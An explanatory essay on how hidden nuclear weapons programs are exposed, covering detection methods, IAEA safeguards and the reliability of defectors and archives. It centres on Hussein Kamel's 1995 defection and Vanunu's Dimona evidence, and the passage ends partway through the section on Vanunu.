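# Defectors, dissidents and seized archives as sources on hidden nuclear programs

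## How nuclear work is hidden and what kinds of source expose it

A clandestine nuclear program is an effort to make nuclear weapons, or the material for them, that a state hides from other states and from international inspectors. Israel, Taiwan, Iraq, Iran and Syria have all hidden nuclear facilities or weapons research. Satellites can photograph buildings, and intelligence services can intercept messages and track purchases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, measures nuclear material and collects dust samples. Other evidence comes from people who worked in a program, or from its own papers. How much these people and papers add depends on what the technical methods miss, which depends on the steps of making a bomb.

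### Two routes to a bomb and the traces they leave

Producing the nuclear material is the hardest stage of building a nuclear weapon, according to *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment. One route is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, from about 0.7 percent in natural uranium to around 90 percent for a weapon. This is now usually done by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The other route uses a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the more common uranium-238 into plutonium. Workers then dissolve the used fuel in acid and extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. The IAEA's yardstick for a first bomb is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

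Either material must still be weaponized, which means designing, testing and assembling a usable weapon. The simplest design fires one piece of enriched uranium into another, like a shell down a gun barrel, and a competent team could skip even the tests of its chemical explosives. An implosion design squeezes the core from all sides with high explosives, which engineers generally have to test many times before the design works.

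These steps differ in how easily they can be detected. In 2005 the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* gave figures for a state that wants material for about ten bombs a year. A plutonium reactor of that capacity gives off some 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap. An IAEA expert group estimated in 1999 that an air sampler could detect a small plant's krypton more than 100 kilometers downwind. A centrifuge plant for the same ten bombs needs roughly 10,000 machines, 10,000 square meters of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, so it looks like many other large commercial buildings. The expert group estimated that a plant making one bomb's worth a year would release only between a hundredth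 of a gram and one gram of enriched uranium. A network of 26 sampling stations would probably detect reprocessing across the most likely parts of a million square kilometers of the Middle East, but would detect centrifuges in only a very small part of that area.

Dust is far more useful once inspectors are inside a building. They wipe filter paper along walls and equipment, and a laboratory measures the particles. The IAEA found plutonium in North Korea's reprocessing plant and highly enriched uranium at an Iranian centrifuge site this way. The method is good for confirming suspicions about a particular site but poor for finding hidden ones.

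Purchases also leave evidence. Some centrifuges need maraging steel, an unusually strong alloy, and an older electromagnetic method of enrichment needs very large magnets. But most such goods have civilian uses, and a careful buyer can further disguise their purpose. Iraq ordered magnet poles 4.5 meters across from a European foundry as unfinished iron and machined them at home.

Weaponization leaves the least physical evidence of any stage of nuclear work. Explosive tests for a bomb resemble tests for ordinary munitions. The National Academies judged that a state that accepts some risk to its workers could assemble weapons in almost any large building, and a store the size of a house could hold hundreds of them. Radiation from such a store is detectable only within about 100 meters, and shielding shortens that distance. The remaining evidence consists of the scientists who know what they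 are working on, and their calculations, test results and orders. The National Academies called human intelligence the surest way to locate a hidden store of weapons or material.

States can also hide the usual signs of a large plant. Iraq's main electromagnetic enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence because it stood inside a big military zone, and no visible power supply because the cable ran underground from a substation several kilometers away. The Office of Technology Assessment, drawing largely on the inspector David Kay, reported that outsiders confirmed the plant's purpose only in the early summer of 1991, after Iraqis moved large saucer-shaped objects just ahead of an inspection. In a 1945 letter quoted in Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov urged moving his country's first plutonium complex to a lake. Lake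 water would cool the reactors without cooling towers, which would have produced clouds of steam.

A lake does not hide the workforce, though. South Africa's secret bomb program was small, but it reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life, with never more than 300 at once. Iraq's program employed more than 20,000.

### What inspectors could check before and after 1991

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and sampling by which the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. For two decades inspectors worked much like auditors, comparing a plant's books with their own measurements, sealing containers, installing cameras and looking for missing material.

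An audit of this kind can show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) recount in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that the IAEA recognized a state might build a wholly separate program, with no flow of material to or from declared plants. But the agency believed that such a program would give its inspectors nothing to detect, and that no government would tolerate inspectors searching its territory for one. It expected states with their own intelligence services to raise the alarm.

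Iraq was a treaty member with a full safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited it regularly. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) pointed out that part of Iraq's secret program was near the research sites they were checking, but the inspectors still missed it. In principle they could have asked for a special inspection of an undeclared location, but they did not know of one to inspect.

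After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA access throughout Iraq. In an oral history from PNNL, a US national laboratory, one inspector calls the terms "dream conditions for verification". Inspectors found work on enrichment, experiments in reprocessing and a weapon design under development.

Ordinary safeguards grew stronger afterwards but remained far weaker than the inspection powers in Iraq. In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed the right to special inspections. Inspectors also gained the right to take environmental samples at declared sites. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, under which a state reports much more about its nuclear activities and admits inspectors to nuclear-related places beyond its declared facilities. Each state has to agree to it separately. As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force,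 144 of which also had a protocol. Even with a protocol, checking for undeclared work takes time. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, but the IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was still evaluating whether 61 others had undeclared work.

A government can also refuse inspections, as North Korea did in 1993 when the IAEA invoked a special inspection there, and as Iran is doing now. In June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, and it has still not let inspectors see the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* quotes the agency as saying it does not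 know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. Satellites show activity at the bombed enrichment sites, but inspectors cannot tell what it is, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported in November that inspectors also cannot account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

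Carlson and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect the IAEA to detect undeclared work without help. They write that information from states was very important in most, and perhaps all, of the cases where the agency had found a breach by 2020. Some of this information comes from national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception), and the rest comes from people and documents.

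### Kinds of human and documentary source

| Kind of source | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | An insider who leaves a state's service and gives information to another state or to inspectors | Hussein Kamel, Iraq, 1995 |
| Whistleblower | An insider who reports wrongdoing to an authority or the public, with or without leaving the country or employer | Mordechai Vanunu, Israel, 1986 |
| Exile group | An organized political opposition abroad that publishes information about its home state | National Council of Resistance of Iran, on Natanz, 2002 |
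| Secretly copied files | Records or photographs that someone copies without the owner's knowledge, leaving the originals in place | Photographs of Syria's al-Kibar reactor, 2007 |
| Seized archive | A body of a program's own records that inspectors or a foreign intelligence service take | Baghdad, 1991; Tehran, 2018 |

The boundaries between these kinds of source are loose. An insider who flees abroad to report wrongdoing to a foreign government is both a whistleblower and a defector. An exile group is usually not an insider, so it relies on someone inside the country or in another government for what it publishes. Its credibility therefore depends on a person the public cannot question.

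People and documents also have different weaknesses as sources. A defector can answer follow-up questions, but may misremember or lie. A document cannot be questioned, but analysts can check the thousands of pages in a large archive against one another and against outside evidence. Forensic tests should reveal recent alterations to old paper. The National Academies warned that electronic records may be impossible to authenticate, which is a weakness of copied computer files.

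Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who campaigned for disarmament, was among those who wrote about "societal verification", a proposal to encourage whistleblowers. States would make it illegal to take part in prohibited weapons work, require citizens to report it to an international commission and guarantee immunity to anyone who reported it. The National Academies thought this might deter cheating, because a government can never be certain of its staff's loyalty, even after screening them. They expected human sources to be more useful against secret production than against secret stockpiles, because production needs at least several hundred people, while a stockpile needs only a handful of guards.

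### Discovery, notification and publication

Accounts of how a site "came to light" often treat three separate events as one: an intelligence service learns of the site (discovery), someone tells the IAEA (notification), and someone tells the public (publication). These events can be years apart and need not happen in that order.

In North Korea's case, detection, press coverage and confirmation came years apart. US satellites spotted construction of its small plutonium reactor at Yongbyon in the early 1980s. By July 1989 American newspapers were reporting on a suspected reprocessing plant there, after reports in the South Korean press. A reader in 1989 might have thought the site had just been discovered, though it had been under suspicion for several years. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but put off its inspection agreement until 1992, when IAEA inspectors finally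 got in and confirmed that it had separated plutonium.

Governments have a reason to delay sharing a finding, since doing so may expose the person or sensor behind it. The National Academies' answer was to leave out the sensitive source and make the case with corroborating evidence, using commercial satellite photographs to fix the location. That is sensible, but inspectors or the public may then see different evidence from what started the inquiry. Anyone later assessing what a defector or exile group contributed has to allow for the possibility of an earlier source that is still secret.

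The National Academies also argued that in every known case US intelligence had noticed a foreign weapons effort relatively early, well before the first bomb. If so, insiders rarely revealed that a program existed. But analysts could still underestimate a program they had noticed. The National Academies conceded in the same review that Iraq's program was more extensive than analysts had believed, and Tarmiya's true function was not confirmed until after the war. An insider is more likely to reveal the location, size or purpose of something that outsiders already half suspect.

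### Five questions to ask of a source

An insider's account should be judged first by what that person could see directly. Secret programs divide up knowledge so that no single insider can give away much. Mikhail Gladyshev, who rose to chief engineer of a Soviet plutonium plant, recalled handing over boxes of plutonium paste without knowing how much plutonium they held. Bukharin reports that Gladyshev did not know the production plans even as chief engineer. If he had defected, he could have described the chemistry in detail but only guessed at the number of bombs. The same test applies to documents, because an archive from one department may contain nothing about the work of another.

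A source's motive does not settle whether its claims are true. The National Academies attributed the serious leaks from American and Soviet programs to ideology or greed, and many of those leaks were accurate. An exile group that wants its government overthrown may still correctly locate a secret site. Motive is more useful for judging where a source is likely to exaggerate, for example about how soon a bomb will be ready.

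Provenance is the record of where a claim or document came from and who handled it. Each person who handled it had a chance to select, alter or invent material. Assessing a seized archive therefore requires finding out who chose which pages to release and whether inspectors can examine the originals.

Corroboration means support from evidence that does not depend on the same source. In circular reporting, one claim arrives through several channels and is mistaken for independent confirmation. Carlson and colleagues want the IAEA to treat everything it receives from third parties as questionable until it has confirmed it independently. The agency's work in South Africa, which gave up its bombs and opened its records, is a good example of corroboration. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's original production records to recalculate its output, and found that the waste uranium should contain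 substantially more uranium-235 than the official accounts listed. They measured samples of the waste, and the results agreed with the calculation. The remaining uncertainty was less than 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, about the amount the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

The age of a source's information depends on when he last had access, not on when he talked. The Soviet Union kept German scientists away from direct weapons work and, to make their knowledge out of date, held them for a two-year cooling-off period before letting them go home. They still gave the West much of its early data on the program's facilities, people and technical direction. How quickly information goes out of date also depends on what it describes. A reactor will still be where a defector saw it five years earlier, but a stock of bomb material could have been moved in an ordinary van a week after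 he left.

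## Hussein Kamel's defection from Iraq in 1995

Lieutenant General Hussein Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. From 1987 he ran the state organization that developed Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, and for long periods he oversaw the nuclear program too. In August 1995 he fled to Jordan. Within two weeks Iraqi officials admitted to weapons they had denied for four years and led inspectors to more than half a million pages of hidden records. Iraq made most of these disclosures before UN inspectors had interviewed Kamel, although he often gets the credit for them. When inspectors did interview him, he denied one of the most important disclosures.

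Two bodies were inspecting Iraq at the time. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), under the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, covered missiles and chemical and biological weapons, while the IAEA covered the nuclear program with UNSCOM's help. Iraq wanted both to close their files so that the Security Council would lift sanctions. That seemed fairly close by June 1995, when Ekeus reported that Iraq had done most of what the Council required on missiles and chemical weapons. Biological weapons were the main exception. As late as March, Iraq had declared only a small defensive research program with a staff of ten, although it could not account for supplies of growth media for culturing bacteria.

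### From the July admission to the Amman interview

UNSCOM's report of October 1995, in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), recounts the events almost day by day. On 1 July Iraqi officials told Ekeus for the first time that the biological program had been offensive. They said they had produced large quantities of two agents but had never put any into weapons. On 17 July Saddam threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved toward lifting sanctions, and a few days later his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. On 4 August Iraq gave Ekeus what it called a full, final and complete disclosure of the biological program, which again denied that any agents had been put into weapons. The next day the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, repeated the ultimatum to Ekeus.

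Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August and reached Amman the next day. He brought his brother, who had also married a daughter of Saddam's, and both men's families. Saddam sent his son Uday and a cousin to ask for their return, but King Hussein of Jordan refused.

Iraq did not change its position at first. Ekeus passed the ultimatum on to the Security Council on 10 August. In Washington that day, a senior official told reporters that the defections showed how isolated Saddam had become and that American sanctions policy was working, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1995). Two days later the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* (1995) reported that Aziz had said publicly that the defection would not affect Iraq's policy toward the UN, which the agency's analysts took to mean that the ultimatum still stood.

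On 13 August Ekeus received a letter from General Amer Rashid, the oil minister, inviting him back to Baghdad. Rashid wrote that the government had discovered that Kamel had hidden important information about the banned programs. Kamel had supposedly ordered the technical staff to keep it from the inspectors, Aziz and Rashid himself. The head of the IAEA received an identical letter. On 14 August Aziz withdrew the deadline. *The Political Scene* (1995), in MEES, a newsletter on Middle Eastern oil and politics, called the story an unconvincing attempt at damage limitation.

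Ekeus and an IAEA team arrived on 17 August. That evening Iraqi officials withdrew the disclosure they had submitted 13 days earlier. They now said that just before the Gulf War Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, mostly botulinum toxin and anthrax. Over the next two days they admitted that Iraq had built its own Scud-type missile engines.

On 20 August, his last day in Iraq, Ekeus complained publicly that Iraq had given him a lot of new information but no documents to check it against. As his team prepared to leave for the airfield, Rashid contacted him and suggested stopping at a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer diskettes, videotapes and photographs, along with some banned components. Ekeus traveled home through Jordan, where he met Kamel on the evening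 of 22 August.

### The crash program and the farm documents

The biggest nuclear disclosure came in the Baghdad talks, before anyone had opened the boxes at the farm. The IAEA described it that October in the United Nations' *Note du Secrétariat* (1995). In September 1990, a month after invading Kuwait, Iraq had started a crash program to get material for one bomb. It planned to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded fuel for a research reactor at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research center. IAEA inspectors checked the fuel every six months, so Iraq intended to begin right after the November 1990 inspection and finish before the next one.

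Engineers were to recover the uranium chemically, enrich part of it further in a specially built cascade of 50 centrifuges, and turn it into metal. If this had worked, Iraq could have had enough material for a low-yield device by the end of 1991, though its specialists thought they could not have assembled it before the end of 1992. Iraqi officials said the extraction equipment was ready by late January 1991. By then coalition bombing had damaged Tuwaitha, and the extraction never began. IAEA inspectors accounted for all the fuel in May 1991.

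The crash program was therefore no danger by 1995, but it exposed a flaw in safeguards. Iraq had planned its timetable around the gap between two scheduled inspections of material that the IAEA knew about and was checking correctly.

The IAEA counted about 689,000 pages from the farm, of which some 550,000, or 80 percent, concerned the nuclear program. UNSCOM put the total at well over half a million. An IAEA letter in a second United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), dated December, put the number of nuclear pages at almost a million, but that figure also included papers from the Baghdad talks. The page count overstates the quantity of program records, because the boxes contained suppliers' catalogues and extracts from published journals as well as technical records and drawings.

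The documents Iraq handed over after Kamel's defection were most useful on the nuclear side for filling gaps in the papers that IAEA inspectors had seized in Baghdad in 1991. Those earlier papers contained almost nothing on centrifuge research and stopped in mid-1990. The boxes from the farm held many technical reports on centrifuges, which the IAEA could use to check whether it knew the whole of that program. A 198-page progress report by the weapon design team, which Iraqi officials handed over in the talks and not at the farm, covered the later period. It showed that the team had kept working until mid-January 1991 and had spent the months after the war salvaging equipment.

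In September Iraq also admitted that the team had been trying to build a nuclear device. It had previously claimed that the team was only working out what one would require. The IAEA still saw no reason at that stage to revise its overall judgment that Iraq's nuclear weapons program had been larger and more purposeful than Iraq had admitted, but that inspectors and bombing had in practice destroyed, removed or neutralized it.

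The provenance of the farm papers is poor. Iraq had long claimed that it destroyed all such records in 1991. After the find, officials said that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack their important documents and give them to the special security services, without written orders or receipts. Nobody has documented how the boxes got from the security services to a chicken house. Kamel called the claim that he had hidden them on his farm a joke.

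The collection was also incomplete. It included nothing from the headquarters of the military industries or the Ministry of Defense, and UNSCOM suspected that Iraq still held production and purchasing records. Barton Gellman, who covered the inspections for *The Washington Post*, said in Frontline's *a defector's revelations* that the biological papers described research and contained nothing on filling weapons. The papers were still good evidence for what they contained, but the absence of something from them was very weak evidence that it had never existed.

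### What Kamel said about the nuclear program

The interview in Amman lasted about three hours. Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's team in Iraq, asked most of the nuclear questions. UNSCOM's record of the interview, the *Note for the File*, comes from notes that Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM took while someone from the Jordanian royal court translated Kamel's Arabic. People usually call it a transcript, but its exact wording deserves some caution.

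Kamel's most useful information was about Rashdiya, a site on the northern edge of Baghdad. Iraq had admitted having a centrifuge program but claimed to have run it at Tuwaitha. Kamel said the main center was Rashdiya, in former Ministry of Agriculture premises. Engineers there had built centrifuges from both maraging steel and carbon fiber, preferred carbon fiber, and had reached 60,000 revolutions per minute. When Zifferero asked why Iraq had described the project in detail but hidden its location, Kamel answered that hiding the sites was the strategy.

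Kamel confirmed the IAEA's long-held belief that Rashdiya was the site. Iraqi officials also confirmed it at some point in August, but Zifferero spoke on 22 August as though they were still insisting on Tuwaitha. If they were, Kamel confirmed the site before Iraq did.

Kamel said that no nuclear work was continuing but that the blueprints survived on microfiche. He named Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge program, as one of two people who had a lot of information on microfiche. He said that staff of the military industries had been told to take documents home, and he predicted "a new war of searches". He also said that computer disks on the nuclear program were hidden together with two Scud launchers, held by Saddam's Special Guards, and that Saddam's son Qusay knew where. Satellites could not have supplied these leads, but the leads were vague, since Kamel could not say where the disks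 were.

Kamel was hard to follow on other points. He spoke of a new site called "Sodash", where workers digging had found buried equipment from the electromagnetic enrichment project at Tarmiya. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation of the Iraq war, summarized this as a nuclear project unknown to inspectors. This summary goes further than the note clearly supports, because Kamel never explained what Sodash was for.

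Kamel was least reliable about the bomb itself. He described designs of 12, 9 and then 5 tons, made lighter so that an aircraft or missile could carry them, but insisted that these were "only studies". Zifferero objected that nobody spends millions of dollars on plants to enrich uranium by the tens of kilograms just for studies. He then asked Kamel about the crash program that Iraqi officials had described a few days earlier. Kamel said it was not true. He added that Iraq had decided to use the French-supplied reactor fuel once centrifuges were available, but that they were not ready.

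Kamel denied the crash program but conceded its central idea, and the evidence is against him. Iraqi officials backed their account with documents, and in September they explained the planned steps to IAEA specialists. But both Kamel and the officials had motives for their accounts. The officials claimed that Kamel had personally started the crash program, which suited their story that he was to blame for everything. Kamel was presenting himself in Amman as a reformer who had wanted to disclose everything, and being known as the man who had tried to turn safeguarded fuel into a bomb would not have helped him. He may have been wrong to deny that there was an order to start the program, even if he was right about who gave it.

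Kamel did help the inspectors discard some bad evidence. He said a letter that Zifferero showed him was a forgery, and he called Khidir Hamza, the scientist connected with it, a "professional liar".

### Whether fear of Kamel revealed more than Kamel did

The dates support the view that Iraq's fear of what Hussein Kamel would say mattered more than what he said. By the time Ekeus met him, Iraq had already admitted filling weapons with biological agents, disclosed the crash program and handed over the farm documents. The crash program is the clearest case, because Iraq confessed to it after he fled and he then refused to confirm it. If he had talked to the inspectors without Iraq's knowledge, they might have left Amman believing that no such program had existed.

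Iraqi officials could not know what Kamel was telling people in Jordan. If he exposed a weapon before they did, they would look like liars again, and sanctions would be less likely to end. By confessing first, they could at least claim to be cooperating. His departure also made confessing easier, because they could blame him and he was not there to respond.

The interview also shows how easily a witness can seem to corroborate what he has only been told. Kamel said there had been "very few" missile warheads for biological weapons. Ekeus suggested 25, the number Iraq had given him five days earlier, and Kamel said yes. His answer barely corroborates the figure, because Ekeus had supplied it.

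UNSCOM's investigations had begun to undermine Iraq's story before Kamel left, and his defection did not prompt the admission of 1 July. Iraq made some further admissions only when inspectors confronted officials with papers from the farm, including that it had a much larger program to make VX, a nerve agent. Kamel sometimes disclosed information before the government did. He described a design for a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometers about five weeks before Iraqi officials told UNSCOM of designs with that range.

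The regime seems to have had other fears too. In late August a committee of Iraq's intelligence service discussed the defection. Its paper survives as the Wilson Center's *Report by the Director of Iraq's Intelligence Service* (1995) and does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The committee worried that Jordan and the United States wanted to replace Saddam with Kamel, that American forces were gathering in the region, and that Kamel had told the Americans of Iraqi plans to attack Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. This was one committee's view, after the main disclosures, and it does not rule out fear about weapons secrets. But Iraq may have dropped its ultimatum partly because a confrontation with the United States suddenly looked much more dangerous.

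The largest unknown is what Kamel told the intelligence services. Barry reported in the *Newsweek* article *The Defector's Secrets* (2003) that Kamel also spoke to the CIA and British intelligence. He may have been more forthcoming with them, or just less consistent. On 24 August 1995 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, noted a report that Kamel had claimed Iraq was three months from completing a nuclear weapon at the time of the Gulf War. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the committee thought the claim probably referred to the crash program and was "very unlikely to be true". On 22 August Kamel had told Zifferero that Iraq never came close to a test.

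People who took part in or supported the inspections consider the defection very valuable. Scott Ritter, who led UNSCOM's investigations of Iraqi concealment, told Frontline that it added a sense of urgency. Richard Haass, a former US official, said the scale of the revelations surprised him and that they revived UNSCOM when critics were saying there was nothing left to find. In a 1999 letter quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), UNSCOM divided its entire work into the periods before and after the events that followed Kamel's departure.

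That phrase covers everything that happened after Hussein Kamel left, and UNSCOM was much less enthusiastic about the man himself. In its October report, UNSCOM called the farm documents and the admission that records survived one of the most significant breakthroughs in four years. It wrote only that the information from his interview was useful, and the IAEA used a similar word. In December, UNSCOM told the United Nations that Iraq's admissions had spared it long investigations inside Iraq and abroad.

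Sceptics question Kamel's honesty. *What did Kamel Say?* (2003), a post on the blog Technology Job Is No Excuse, cited a report in *The Guardian* that a former UN inspector had come to regard him as a consummate liar. The blogger replied that documents backed up much of what Kamel said, so it could not all be wrong. That seems about right, as Kamel was accurate on Rashdiya but wrong about the crash program and VX. He said Iraq stopped making VX after its war with Iran ended in 1988, but UNSCOM concluded from the new evidence that the VX program ran until December 1990.

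### Motives, return and death

Kamel said he left over policy. He told Ekeus that the regime would never change and was still planning to invade Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. He said he had first thought of resigning but decided he could not work against the regime from inside the country. At a press conference in Jordan, he called for Saddam's overthrow.

The Iraqi intelligence committee gave a less flattering explanation. It said Saddam had put Kamel's industrial organizations under the supervision of presidential auditors, the Special Security service had begun to investigate Kamel and his relatives, and Kamel had stood for the party leadership and lost. Frontline adds that a long feud with Uday had left him afraid for his position and possibly his life. These accounts are compatible and together suggest that Kamel had lost a power struggle and hoped to return as Iraq's next ruler. That would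 have given him reason to expose Saddam's deceptions and play down his own part in them, which roughly matches the pattern of his errors.

Six months after fleeing, Hussein Kamel was dissatisfied with life in Jordan. He accepted Saddam's promise that he and his family would be safe, and returned to Iraq. Within days, the regime forced Saddam's daughters to divorce Hussein Kamel and his brother. Within hours of the divorces, both men were dead, along with their father, their sister and her children.

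Kamel's death ruled out further questions. At the end of the interview, Ekeus had suggested meeting again once his staff had studied the farm documents. At a second interview, he could have shown Kamel the centrifuge reports and the crash program papers, which is the obvious way to test a witness who has already been less than fully truthful.

### The statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons

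After saying that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical weapons, Kamel added, "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." That sentence later became famous, but the interviewers did not follow up on it at the time. Kamel did not say that Iraq had given up on these weapons. It had kept blueprints and missile molds, and he described the two hidden launchers as a first step toward resuming production.

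In 1995 there were reasons both to believe and to doubt Kamel's claim that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. The claim helped a regime he was trying to bring down, and he said he had given the order on chemical weapons himself. But it also matched what Iraq was already saying, and he had spent years helping to deceive inspectors. He was inconsistent about timing, telling Smidovich first that the destruction came after inspectors had started their visits and then that it came before. UNSCOM had found no physical traces to settle the matter. In August 1995, the Iraqi officials who described the destruction of the biological weapons said the order had been oral, and none of them could remember its date.

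British intelligence took the claim fairly seriously. The assessment of 24 August recorded it and judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a hidden chemical stockpile of any significant size. Tim Dowse, who headed the British government's intelligence assessments staff from 2003, told the Iraq Inquiry that there was some doubt whether Kamel was in a position to know about the chemical weapons. Officials later gave more weight to his exposure of a deception campaign directed by Iraq's leadership, which Dowse said "very much coloured our approach thereafter".

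By 2002 American leaders were citing the defection to argue for war. In a speech to veterans that August, Vice President Dick Cheney said that Saddam had resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons, and listed the testimony of Saddam's son-in-law among the sources. Kamel had died six years earlier. Unless he told the CIA something very different, he had testified that nuclear work had stopped.

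President George W. Bush was more careful in Cincinnati on 7 October. He said that the defection had forced Iraq to admit making more than 30,000 liters of anthrax and other biological agents, and spoke of a stockpile that nobody had accounted for. The figure is close to the total that Iraq declared to UNSCOM after the defection. Those declarations also stated that Iraq had destroyed the weapons and the remaining agent in 1991, a claim that Kamel had supported but Bush left out. FAIR, an American media watchdog, found that reporters and commentators had used the defection in the same way for years.

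The interview became public only weeks before the invasion, when Barry's article appeared on 24 February 2003 in the issue of *Newsweek* dated 3 March. He reported that UN inspectors had kept Kamel's statement secret to bluff Saddam into revealing more. According to Democracy Now!, the CIA's spokesman, Bill Harlow, called the story "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue". Two days later Glen Rangwala, an analyst at Cambridge University, obtained a full copy of the note, which contained the sentence, according to Green Left's *'Star witness' told US that weapons were totally destroyed* (2003). *The Guardian* reported on it on 1 March, but most of the American press ignored it.

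Kamel turned out to be largely right. American-led investigators who searched the country after the invasion concluded that Iraq had essentially destroyed its weapons of mass destruction in 1991, although Saddam hoped to rebuild some of them once sanctions ended. In September 2003, after meeting IAEA officials, Iraqi scientists confirmed that there had been no nuclear weapons program for over a decade, Dawn reported.

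In 2006 the CIA reviewed its mistake about Iraq's weapons in a secret paper, which the National Security Archive published in *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012). The review blamed analysts' preconceptions, which had kept them from seeing events as the Iraqis saw them, and found that what Iraq had declared by the end of 1995 was mostly accurate. As *Time* summarized it, the agency believed Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before. The disclosures of August 1995 had done much to create that belief. Although they were the most truthful Iraq had made until then, they persuaded many of the people who received them that Iraq must be hiding more.

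## Insiders who brought out evidence from Israel in 1986 and Taiwan in 1988

Mordechai Vanunu and Chang Hsien-yi came from nuclear programs that inspectors could not search the way they could search Iraq when Hussein Kamel spoke to them. Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and does not let the IAEA inspect its reactor at Dimona. Vanunu, a technician there, gave his evidence to a London newspaper in 1986. Israel kept its weapons and still refuses to discuss them. Taiwan's main research reactor was under safeguards, but the military secretly planned to use plutonium from it. Chang, the deputy director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, informed for the CIA and fled to the United States in January 1988. Taiwan gave up its program within about a year.

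### How a newspaper checked Vanunu

Vanunu worked at the Dimona nuclear center, in the Negev Desert, from late 1976 until the autumn of 1985. His workplaces included Machon 2, the plant that extracts plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. By his account, reproduced in Glaser and Miller (2011), the building has two floors above ground and six below. On two consecutive nights in September 1985, he secretly took about sixty color photographs, including some of a control room and mock-up bomb parts. Soon afterwards the center laid him off along with 180 others, and in January 1986 he left Israel with his photographs and notes.

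The reporter Peter Hounam flew to Australia to meet Vanunu, questioned him for nearly two weeks in Sydney and then brought him to London for experts to test. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam recalls that getting such a big story wrong would have had severe consequences for him, his paper and its editor. The Sunday Times published the article, *Revealed* (1986), on 5 October.

Israel would not comment on Vanunu's evidence but confirmed that he had worked at Dimona, as he had said. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, then interviewed him to look for scientific flaws and found none. Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs, studied the photographs and a transcript and concluded that Israel had been a fully fledged nuclear weapons state for at least a decade. Other scientists, who asked for anonymity because they worked in Britain's nuclear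 industry, agreed.

The specialists' checks were a good test of whether Vanunu knew the plant, because a technician would have found it very hard to invent a whole chemical process, with flow rates, that satisfied several of them. They were a weaker test of how much plutonium the plant made, because the physicists were relying on his figures alone. Taylor said only that the testimony was consistent with a capacity to make ten weapons a year.

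Vanunu also passed on things he had not seen. He said Dimona was enriching uranium with centrifuges and lasers, but he had no access to those areas. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Plutonium Production*, he reported that engineers had raised the reactor's power twice before he arrived.

### From plutonium to warheads

The Sunday Times reported that Dimona produced 40 kilograms of plutonium a year and that Israel had assembled between 100 and 200 weapons, about ten times earlier estimates. The 40 kilograms can be worked out from the "buttons" of plutonium metal that Machon 2 produced. Vanunu said that staff made nine a week, each weighing 130 grams, during the eight months of the year when the plant was running:

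9 buttons × 130 g × 34.6 weeks ≈ 40 kg a year

At 4 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for ten bombs a year. Ten years of production would give 100 bombs and twenty years 200, which matches the published range.

Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel’s Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, went back to the transcripts and found that another of Vanunu's figures gives only half as much. He had described a solution with about 0.175 grams of plutonium per liter, flowing at 20.9 liters an hour. The plant ran day and night for 242 days a year:

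0.175 g × 20.9 liters × 24 hours × 242 days ≈ 21 kg a year

They consider the 40-kilogram figure "most likely incorrect". Vanunu may have counted the plutonium buttons correctly without knowing where the metal came from. If Israel was recycling plutonium from old weapons into new designs, some of it would have passed through the plant twice.

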